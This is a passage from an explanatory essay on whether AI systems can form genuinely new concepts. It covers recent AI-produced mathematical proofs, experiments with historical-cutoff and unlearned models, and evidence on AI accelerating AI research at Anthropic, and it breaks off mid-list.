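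A better sign would be that the method makes other problems easier, and there is some early evidence of this. Besides the original hypothesis, the proof covers the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Alpöge expects the method to extend further. He also writes that one of the ideas in his simpler setting made a celebrated analogue of the Riemann hypothesis very simple to prove. Mathematicians had already proved that analogue, so this would be a simpler proof of a known result. If it holds up, it may be the clearest sign so far of a conceptual advance in this work, though the announcement doesn't make clear how much of the idea came from Claude.

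The neuroscientist Tony Zador has compared the range of fields that human and AI proofs draw on. His *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* concludes that the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Both Zador and Marcus compare the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which depended on searching through enormous numbers of moves. A rewritten proof with less than half a percent of the lines shows that the length of the original code, which made this comparison tempting, came mostly from how Claude had written the argument out. Deep Blue's method also had nothing like the chain of √X lifts, an idea that people can state in a sentence and try to apply elsewhere.

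Zador also recalls that in March the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The second seems to be roughly what happened. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that material well enough to see how it fits together, which gives a language model an advantage unrelated to inventing concepts.

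Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move. The comparison is reasonable on the evidence so far, since that move broke no rules either. The August essay said that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, and that one would probably do so "sooner rather than later". The essay came out before the October release, so its claim that AI's results were relatively easy to reach is out of date. Its criticism about frameworks has held up better, since neither the experts on the zero-free strip, nor the early readers of the Riemann proof, nor Xie in reviewing the October papers, pointed to a new one.

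### Were theorems ever the main product?

If AI can prove the hardest theorems without new frameworks, how much do the frameworks matter? David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to start a machine-learning company, gave an answer in April 2026, before any of these results. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) argues that theorems were never the main product of mathematics. It opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding".

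Bessis's best example is from his work on Garside theory, a specialised branch of algebra. He considers one theorem in an old paper his second-best result, yet its proof took only a few pages once he had the right definitions. The preliminaries were also easy in principle, because they repeated about a dozen earlier papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state.

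Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal, but its definitions appeared in a 700-page book, and he used one of them to solve a well-known problem in his field. The solution did far more for his reputation than the definition had. He thinks this is typical of mathematicians, who reward what he calls official math, the formal derivation of theorems from axioms, and treat the intuition behind it as an afterthought.

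The history of geometry supports Bessis, since Riemann's 1854 lecture was important mainly for what it defined. Counting theorems is a poor way to measure conceptual progress, but without theorems it would be hard to tell useful definitions from useless ones. The problem Bessis solved is some of the best evidence that his own definition was a good one, and Cantor's theorem about closed sets was similar evidence for his transfinite numbers. Bessis also relies largely on his own recollections, and he accepts that research does not always work the way he describes.

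His argument does not imply that AI systems cannot produce good definitions. In October people chose the problems and OpenAI counted the solutions, so developing a theory beyond what each solution needed would have done little to raise the count. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures are. Nobody asked the model to do this in October, so the release gives almost no evidence about whether a model could.

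In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two models of progress in mathematics. In the "checklist model", mathematics advances by settling a list of major problems. In the "generative encounter model", progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes and experience. The year 2026 was extraordinary by the checklist standard, but under the second model much depends on what mathematicians can now do with the results.

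Old theorems may be a better test for new concepts than open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how students at the California Institute of Technology planned a 40-hour competition for teams using AI to solve open problems. After thousands of mathematicians objected, the organisers and some of their critics agreed to look for new proofs of known results instead. One candidate for replacement was a 1963 proof of more than 250 pages that filled an entire journal issue. Mathematicians already accept the theorem, so a new proof is valuable only if it is shorter, clearer or more useful than the old one, and a good new concept is one of the main ways to achieve that.

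## Experiments that test for concepts absent from the training data

A withheld-concept test controls a system's training data from the start, which outsiders cannot do for the models behind the proofs of 2026. In its ideal form, experimenters would:

1. choose a concept with a well-documented history and collect what people wrote before anyone had it;
2. train a system on that collection alone, and check that nothing later has slipped in;
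3. give the system the problems that people faced at the time, in the terms they used;
4. see whether it forms the concept, and whether it then uses the concept on other problems.

So far, nobody seems to have done all of this with a model anywhere near as capable as the best current ones.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described the best-known test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a feature for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Zhang (2026) reports that Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of test for other known breakthroughs. They would let the system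 ask for experiments, and experts would supply the results of any that were possible at the time.

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein conceived the equivalence principle in 1907, published it soon after, and used it in 1911 to predict that the sun's gravity bends starlight. The model's training data would therefore contain the step that Zahavy regards as the real jump. The model would still have to connect gravity with the geometry of space and time and find the equations of general relativity. A 1906 cutoff would test whether the model could make the jump to the equivalence principle.

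Success would be strong evidence that a learned system can form a new concept, but failure would be only weak evidence that it can't. Thousands of physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein, and none arrived at general relativity independently. A fairer test would use a discovery that several people made separately. For example, Wessel and Argand found the geometric interpretation of complex numbers within about ten years of each other, and Bolyai and Lobachevsky each developed non-Euclidean geometry in the 1820s.

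However, testing for earlier discoveries leaves less text to train on. The corpus in *A Language Model from 1913* starts in 1700, but most of its 54 billion tokens come from the nineteenth century. A model trained only on text from before 1500 would have so little data that it probably could not discuss algebra, let alone extend it.

### Models trained only on old texts

Several groups have nevertheless built models with historical cutoffs. The largest with published details is talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Others cover different languages, such as the models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which were trained on Polish texts written before 1918.

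*A Language Model from 1913* introduces a model called TypewriterLM and compares it with four others, using questions about historical events. An answer counts as recall if it gives correct information that was not already in the question:

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
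| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column measures leakage, meaning later knowledge that got into the training data. The smallest models appear to have little leakage partly because they retained hardly anything from training, including what they were supposed to learn. Talkie's leaked knowledge includes the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM's includes the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library catalogues often date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, which lets later volumes into the training data. Low average leakage is not enough for the 1911 test, since one article about Einstein's theory would compromise the test more than a thousand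 about politics.

Researchers also measure how poorly a model predicts accounts of events after its training cutoff, in bits per byte of text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, divides this figure by a modern model's figure for the same text, because some passages are harder to predict than others. The ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But it also rose by 9% for a model whose training data included the history book used in the test, so a rise does not prove that a cutoff has worked.

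Later ideas can also enter a model after pretraining, when developers teach it to answer questions. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a current Claude model to judge its answers. TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. Apart from common function words, they allowed each example answer to contain only words from the old passage it was based on.

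The most direct attempt at a discovery used GPT-1900, also known as Machina Mirabilis. Its creator, the independent researcher Michael Hla, hoped that it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. According to Zhang, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the facts.

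That one answer is weak evidence. Hla knew which answers to look for, and a model that produces enough plausible sentences will sometimes produce one that matches a later discovery. Newton had described light as a stream of particles about two centuries earlier, so a version of the idea was probably in the training data. Unlike Bombelli, GPT-1900 did not develop its idea any further.

Levine and colleagues have not reported any discoveries by talkie, but they tested it on the programming language Python, which its sources could not have described. After seeing some example functions, talkie wrote a few correct new ones, all of them one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it changed a plus to a minus to produce the function that moves them back. Talkie can thus apply familiar ideas in an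 unfamiliar notation, much as the model of 1500 might calculate with i after someone explained it.

These failures are weak evidence about larger models. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about representing the past, talkie's chat version scored 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Scanned books are part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on text from ordinary scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human-transcribed text. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

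Talkie's developers planned to release a larger model in summer 2026, and estimated that the available old text could eventually be enough to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. Even the model they hope to build would be years behind the systems that proved the famous theorems of 2026, so the 1911 test may remain out of reach because there is too little old text.

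### Making a modern model forget

Removing one concept from a capable modern model would be much easier. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that telling the model to behave as if it lived in the past does not reliably work, because later knowledge still affects its answers. Unlearning goes further by training the model until it stops revealing the chosen knowledge.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried this with 20 well-known algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they rewarded a model for readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They then set programming problems that needed the algorithm or something equally fast, and gave the model 128 trials with each level of help. The results for Gemma-4-12B, the largest of the three, include these:

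| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's | Finding shortest routes | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Euclid's | Finding the greatest common divisor | 37.5% | 40.6% | 67.2% |
| Moore's vote | Finding an item that fills over half of a list | 0% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| Strassen's | Multiplying matrices | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Hungarian | Assigning jobs at the lowest cost | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |

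Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints. The step-by-step results show that Gemma could still program Strassen's method once someone had explained it, so it lacked the idea.

But the figures could be too high or too low. Unlearning was incomplete, and the three models still revealed knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm in 18% to 28% of the questions that checked for it, so some of the successes may have come from memory. Removing the Hungarian algorithm also cut Gemma's score on a mathematics competition from 82.2% to 53.3%, which may help explain why the model did so badly on that algorithm even with detailed instructions.

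Zhao and colleagues also tested four models without unlearning, only preventing them from writing an algorithm's name. Two of these models were larger, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The four models' success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. They had apparently been using the names to retrieve what they remembered, so solving such a problem is normally weak evidence that a model could have invented the solution.

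The problems also told the models how fast their programs had to be, a hint that Strassen did not have.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more thorough version for mathematics. Experimenters would remove a theorem, its paraphrases and the lemmas that lead up to it, then ask the model to prove it again in a proof assistant, which would determine whether the proof was correct. But the experimenters would still have to state the theorem, and the statement would already contain a concept such as i or ω.

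### Hindsight in the question

The way a test presents the evidence can also reveal the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures this effect with a 20-billion-parameter model. The model received two rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones, with 12 trials each. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

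With meaningful names for the quantities, the model was right in 87% of the trials. With neutral names it was right in 48%. Even that figure is flattering, because the model still got relativity right every time. Its mathematics contains the expression

1/√(1 − v²)

which is recognisable whatever the quantities are called. In the other four cases, the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials with neutral names.

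Memory does not fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, in the invented cases, which the model cannot have read about. The names must have contained clues, as "aether" does for anyone who knows that physicists abandoned the idea. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. This removes such clues from the wording but, as the relativity case shows, may not remove them from the structure of the problem.

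Experimenters can also introduce hindsight less obviously, by rewriting a prompt until the model gives the answer they want. Philosophers distinguish between a theory that predicts a fact and one that accommodates it because somebody built the theory to fit that fact. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that most correct outputs of learned systems are closer to accommodation, since training selected the system for its success on similar patterns. A rediscovery would be more convincing if the experimenters fixed the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring before seeing any answers.

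### Unfamiliar strategies

Other experiments leave history aside and test whether training on some problems helps with problems that need a different approach. *OMEGA* is a mathematics benchmark with three kinds of test, which it bases on Boden's types of creativity:

- *Exploratory* tests use the same skills on more complex problems.
- *Compositional* tests require a model to combine skills that it learned separately.
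- *Transformative* tests require an unconventional strategy in place of the familiar one.

For example, a model might learn to cover small boards with dominoes by trying different arrangements. A larger board would be an exploratory test, and the mutilated chessboard would be a transformative one. Programs generate the problems and check the answers, so the experimenters control what the model practises on.

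Training Qwen models on the benchmark noticeably improved their performance on the exploratory tests, but only to a limited extent on the compositional ones and hardly at all on the transformative ones. These models come from the generation of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from 2025, and are far behind those of late 2026. The result is therefore better evidence about one way of training small models than about what current systems can do. People also already knew the strategies that were missing from the practice problems, and the models may well have seen them in pretraining.

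### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A related dispute is over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it got from pretraining. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training, giving each model many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

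1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that training had made the model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

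Critics replied that many attempts give a model many chances to guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses will include it about 23% of the time. Also in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported the opposite result. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

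Even a thousand failures in a row show only that the chance of success is probably below about 0.3%, so this kind of experiment can't prove that an ability was completely absent. The dispute is about whether a system can reach an ability in practice, and a large enough rise in the chance of success matters whether or not we call the ability new.

Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' unlearning experiment, detailed feedback on failed attempts made one model more reliable on the algorithms it could already recover. Its average success rate rose from 20.5% to as much as 36.6%, but it recovered ten of the 20 algorithms with or without the feedback.

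### Planets and chess

A system's answers may not reveal which concepts it has formed, so some researchers look inside. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. The planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. The network learned to predict the planets' paths accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to output forces, and searched for a formula that matched these outputs. They did not find Newton's law. As Zhang describes, the network had in effect a different law for each set of solar systems, and each was wrong in its own way.

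Accurate prediction therefore does not show that a system has found the concept behind its data. But the network's failure does not show that learned systems cannot discover gravity, because its task did not require gravity. A lone planet repeats the same ellipse, so its past path is enough to predict its future one. Kepler described these ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Newton's law was valuable because it covered planets, moons and falling objects, but the network's training did not reward finding such a general law.

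Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the unit distance counterexample a genuine conceptual advance because the AI model introduced some small new abstractions on the way to it. Mullainathan added that the model still combined ideas from the existing literature.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, provides more encouraging evidence. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its training data contained no human games or human chess concepts. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in its network that distinguished the sequences of moves it rated highest from slightly worse ones. They kept only patterns that another network could learn from examples and that did not fit human games well.

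Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, all four did better on new ones. Practice may account for part of the improvement, and four players are a small sample. Still, this is rare evidence that people can learn ideas a network formed without human examples.

The patterns do not fit neatly into either of Asvin G.'s categories. Like explicit concepts, they passed from the network to other players, but only through examples, because nobody had a name or definition for them. They also left the rules of chess unchanged. AlphaZero is good evidence that a learned system can form concepts its data never contained, but not that it can make an ontological leap.

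### Asking for new concepts directly

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, asked language models to invent scientific and technical concepts. Three models produced 32,400 new concepts from 450 existing ones in communications, electromagnetics and AI. In some cases the models modified the parts of a concept one by one, and in others they received only its name and definition. Eight members of the research team rated a sample of 360 new concepts for novelty and plausibility, with three ratings for each concept and 1,080 judgements in total.

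The paper's chart shows that raters found 17 of the 360 concepts, or 4.7%, to be both novel and plausible. The paper's headline result gives 4.7% as the share of highly novel concepts that met both standards, but 81 concepts were highly novel, so that share was 21%.

Either figure shows that a model's stranger suggestions are not all nonsense, but neither shows that any of them is a useful new concept. The raters belonged to the team that designed the study, and plausibility is a low standard. For example, the paper includes among its good ideas a refrigerator lining that absorbs ethylene gas to slow fruit ripening, but shops already sell ethylene absorbers for fridges. Plausibility could also be the wrong standard for the most radical ideas, since raters may judge them by the old rules, like the critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop.

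Yan and colleagues also tested whether models could produce real concepts that scientists published after the models' training ended. The models recovered 85% of them, but this was a controlled test in which the targets were fairly simple combinations of existing ideas. The result is good evidence of combinational creativity in the models tested, which included GPT-4o and are now well out of date. The experiment did not test the other kinds of creativity.

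### Artificial mathematical communities

All of these experiments test one system at a time, usually for minutes or hours, whereas complex numbers and non-Euclidean geometry took many people several generations to develop. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) suggest building communities of artificial mathematicians and comparing the mathematics they develop, a proposal they call "natural mathematics".

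They start from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's description of a mathematical practice as

P = (L, S, R, Q, M)

Here L is the language and its concepts, S the accepted statements, R the accepted forms of reasoning, Q the questions that people consider important, and M the community's standards and aims. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would add one statement to S. Accepting √−1 as a number changed L, and then much of the rest. Kitcher sees the history of mathematics as a series of such changes to the whole practice.

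Experimenters could vary the communities' starting conditions, for example by giving some a vocabulary for whole numbers but not for shapes, and others the reverse. If most communities arrived at something like complex numbers, that would suggest that mathematicians with different histories tend to need the concept. If hardly any did, the concept may depend more on the particular interests of Italian algebraists than we suppose. The communities might also form useful concepts that people have never formed, which a test based on rediscovery would not count as successes.

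Such communities could keep apparently useless concepts, as Cao and Yang recommend, and their members could set their own questions. The homology experiment, with its two competing agents, is a small step in this direction. But the communities would have the same leakage problem as a single model. If their members are language models trained on the modern internet, giving them a smaller starting vocabulary will not remove what they have already learned about complex numbers.

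## Whether automating AI research requires new concepts

The experiments so far do not settle whether a learned system can make an ontological leap. That leaves open one premise of the argument that automated AI research would stall:

1. Further progress in AI needs new concepts.
2. Learned systems cannot form new concepts.
3. So if AI systems took over AI research, progress would eventually stop.

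One argument that AI research cannot be automated is that it requires new concepts and learned systems cannot form them. "Concepts" must mean the same thing in both claims. AlphaZero's chess concepts suggest that learned systems can form at least implicit ones. The argument can still hold if "concepts" means ontological leaps, such as accepting √−1 as a number. But it then depends on AI being unable to progress without such leaps, which is a much stronger claim than that AI needs new ideas.

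The argument also assumes that people stop contributing. If researchers kept working alongside AI systems, they could come up with the new concepts themselves. Progress would then continue, though more slowly than under full automation.

### Where past progress came from

AI models improve because developers use more computing power or because they use it better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithms become about six times as efficient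 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5 × 10²³ in three years.

"Algorithms" here covers everything from new network designs to careful tuning. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much each innovation contributed to the efficiency gains made between 2012 and 2023. Most of the innovations they considered had small effects. The largest contribution came from replacing recurrent networks with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

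A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones, through a calculation called attention:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers representing token j. The lists qᵢ and kⱼ have length d, and their product measures how relevant token j is to token i. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. For example, if two tokens have scores of 1.1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 3 and 1, so the tokens get weights of 75% and 25%.

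Every part of this formula was familiar. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, and Google researchers removed the recurrent part in 2017. They dropped the rule that a network should process a sequence in order, so the transformer may count as a modest transformation in Boden's terms. It is arguably closer to a conceptual revolution in Fanelli's sense, because researchers soon used the same design for images and proteins. But it was not an ontological leap, since researchers could have defined it completely with the mathematics of 2014.

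Training on checked reasoning was another major advance. Its effect shows up when we compare a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, with its score on a broad index of capabilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
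| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though o1 and o3 were hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting text. The research organisation Epoch AI similarly found that, across several measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and have since improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

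Yet training on checked reasoning was combinational creativity, because it combined ideas that people already had. Reinforcement learning was decades old, programs for checking answers were older still, and researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps. Making these ideas work together still took a great deal of skill.

Better candidates for conceptual leaps come from earlier. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could read a description of any other machine and imitate it, which made procedures into objects that other procedures could work on. In 1948 Claude Shannon made information a quantity that engineers could measure in bits. AI research still depends on both ideas, but its rapid progress since 2012 seems not to have needed another such leap.

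This makes it doubtful that progress in AI always needs new concepts, though the next stage still might. Developers have been spending much more on computing, which may have hidden a shortage of ideas. Some human abilities, such as learning a new subject from a few examples and retaining it for years, might also require a concept that nobody has yet.

### Is skilled use of existing concepts enough?

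Some people think AI systems could improve themselves a great deal without any new concepts. They point out that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly even among people. Most researchers spend their careers using concepts that textbooks already describe. A system that used all of these concepts well, in every combination, could find many improvements that people have missed. It could also test unfamiliar ideas in simulations and train itself on the results.

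Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who has written about concept formation and AI risk, has long been sceptical of this. He treats new concepts as a sign of a deeper kind of understanding, not as a requirement for dangerous AI, and he thinks language models have largely lacked that understanding. In his view, a model that really understood an idea could find it in unexpected places and reshape it in response to new evidence. He has therefore also denied that language models use their existing concepts skilfully.

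Benson-Tilsen is not impressed by new definitions as such, because a short script could print thousands of them by combining properties from a list. He would be much more impressed by a model that formed concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at about the same rate, in a field that needed them. One of his examples is angular momentum, which physicists calculate from a particle's position r and momentum p as

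L = r × p

Someone could remove every mention of it from a model's training data, then test whether the model could learn to reason about it from a few examples. He later called this test underspecified. Physicists worked with angular momentum long before anyone defined the product in that formula, so it is unclear how much else the experimenters would have to remove.

The mathematical results of 2026, such as OpenAI's zero-free strip, count against the claim that models use existing concepts poorly. They do not meet Benson-Tilsen's main challenge, because no model has yet supplied new concepts at the rate a scientist does. But automated AI research may be able to go a long way without meeting that challenge, and we need evidence from AI research itself to find out how far.

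### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

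Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's staff suggest that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

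They also guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share below half.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions protect information that could speed up its competitors. The redacted material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported no sign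 of bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A shortage of concepts would be one such bottleneck, so the part of the assessment on bottlenecks bears most directly on the stalling argument.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from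 current models.

Anthropic's earlier statements had been more cautious. In August, it wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

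None of this shows AI systems supplying new concepts, because Anthropic's researchers were still involved and the measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers, where new concepts probably matter least. But the figures show that research can speed up a great deal before anyone has shown that AI can supply new concepts. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially without automating all of it.

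### TasteVal

METR measured a company's overall progress, which combines the work of people and AI systems. TasteVal, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether models can decide which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, call this "experimental research taste" and separate it from programming by dividing the work between two agents:

- The *Researcher*, which is either the model under test or a human expert, describes an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next.
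- The *Coder*, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs the experiment and reports back. Nobody tells it whether the Researcher is a person.

The eight tasks include selecting training text and defending models against hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

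Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but doubled every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The models have mostly become quicker at reaching good solutions, and have improved more slowly at finding better ones.

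Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the solutions were. They had another Claude model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' official submissions into four classes, and then labelled the experts' submissions too:

| Class | Meaning | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Adjusts a known recipe | Most submissions from weaker runs | 20% |
| Composed | Combines known parts in a new way | Most submissions from stronger runs | 72% |
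| Modified | Changes the structure of a known part | Rare until recent models | 8% |
| Invented | Has a part that does not exist in the literature | None | None |

The models' best runs also contained about 1,600 other experiments, including failed ones, and none of these counted as invented either. But the experts' count was also zero, so this is not good evidence for the stalling argument. Either the tasks did not call for invention, or 40 hours of computing was too little to make it worthwhile. We therefore cannot tell from this test whether the models are worse than people at inventing. The test does show that a model can outperform experienced researchers on realistic problems by tuning and combining what is already known.

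Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress could slow if further gains required novel ideas. TasteVal assigns each Researcher a problem, so it does not test the ability to choose what to work on, which is part of research taste.

### How much a human bottleneck would slow research

Suppose that AI systems can do everything in AI research except make conceptual leaps. Let s be the share of research time that people used to spend on leaps, and suppose that AI makes all the other work a times as fast. A project that used to take one year now takes s + (1 − s)/a years, so the total speed-up is

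1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. With s = 0.1 and a = 10, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 years, so the speed-up is about 5.3. With s = 0.3, it takes 0.37 years, and the speed-up is 2.7.

| Share of time spent on leaps | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work 100 times as fast | Other work instantaneous |
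|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However fast the other work becomes, the overall speed-up never exceeds 1/s. Even a threefold speed-up would be far from a stall in research. But because of this limit, a large speed-up in one kind of work can produce a much smaller one overall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. If writing code used to take half of their time, and they now write the same code eight times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 1.8.

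By the same calculation, if researchers now work ten times as fast as before, leaps can have taken at most a tenth of their time before the speed-up. Cotra estimates that a doubling of Anthropic's overall progress implies a speed-up of roughly this size. She reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be arriving two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. She rounds this up to about 10 because the easiest improvements have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

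These numbers are rough, and if Tadepalli is right about computing power, the speed-up in labour is smaller. With a speed-up of 4, leaps could take up to a quarter of researchers' time. Either way, the estimates suggest that leaps have not been a large part of recent AI research, which agrees with the history of the transformer and reasoning models.

The formula has several weaknesses:

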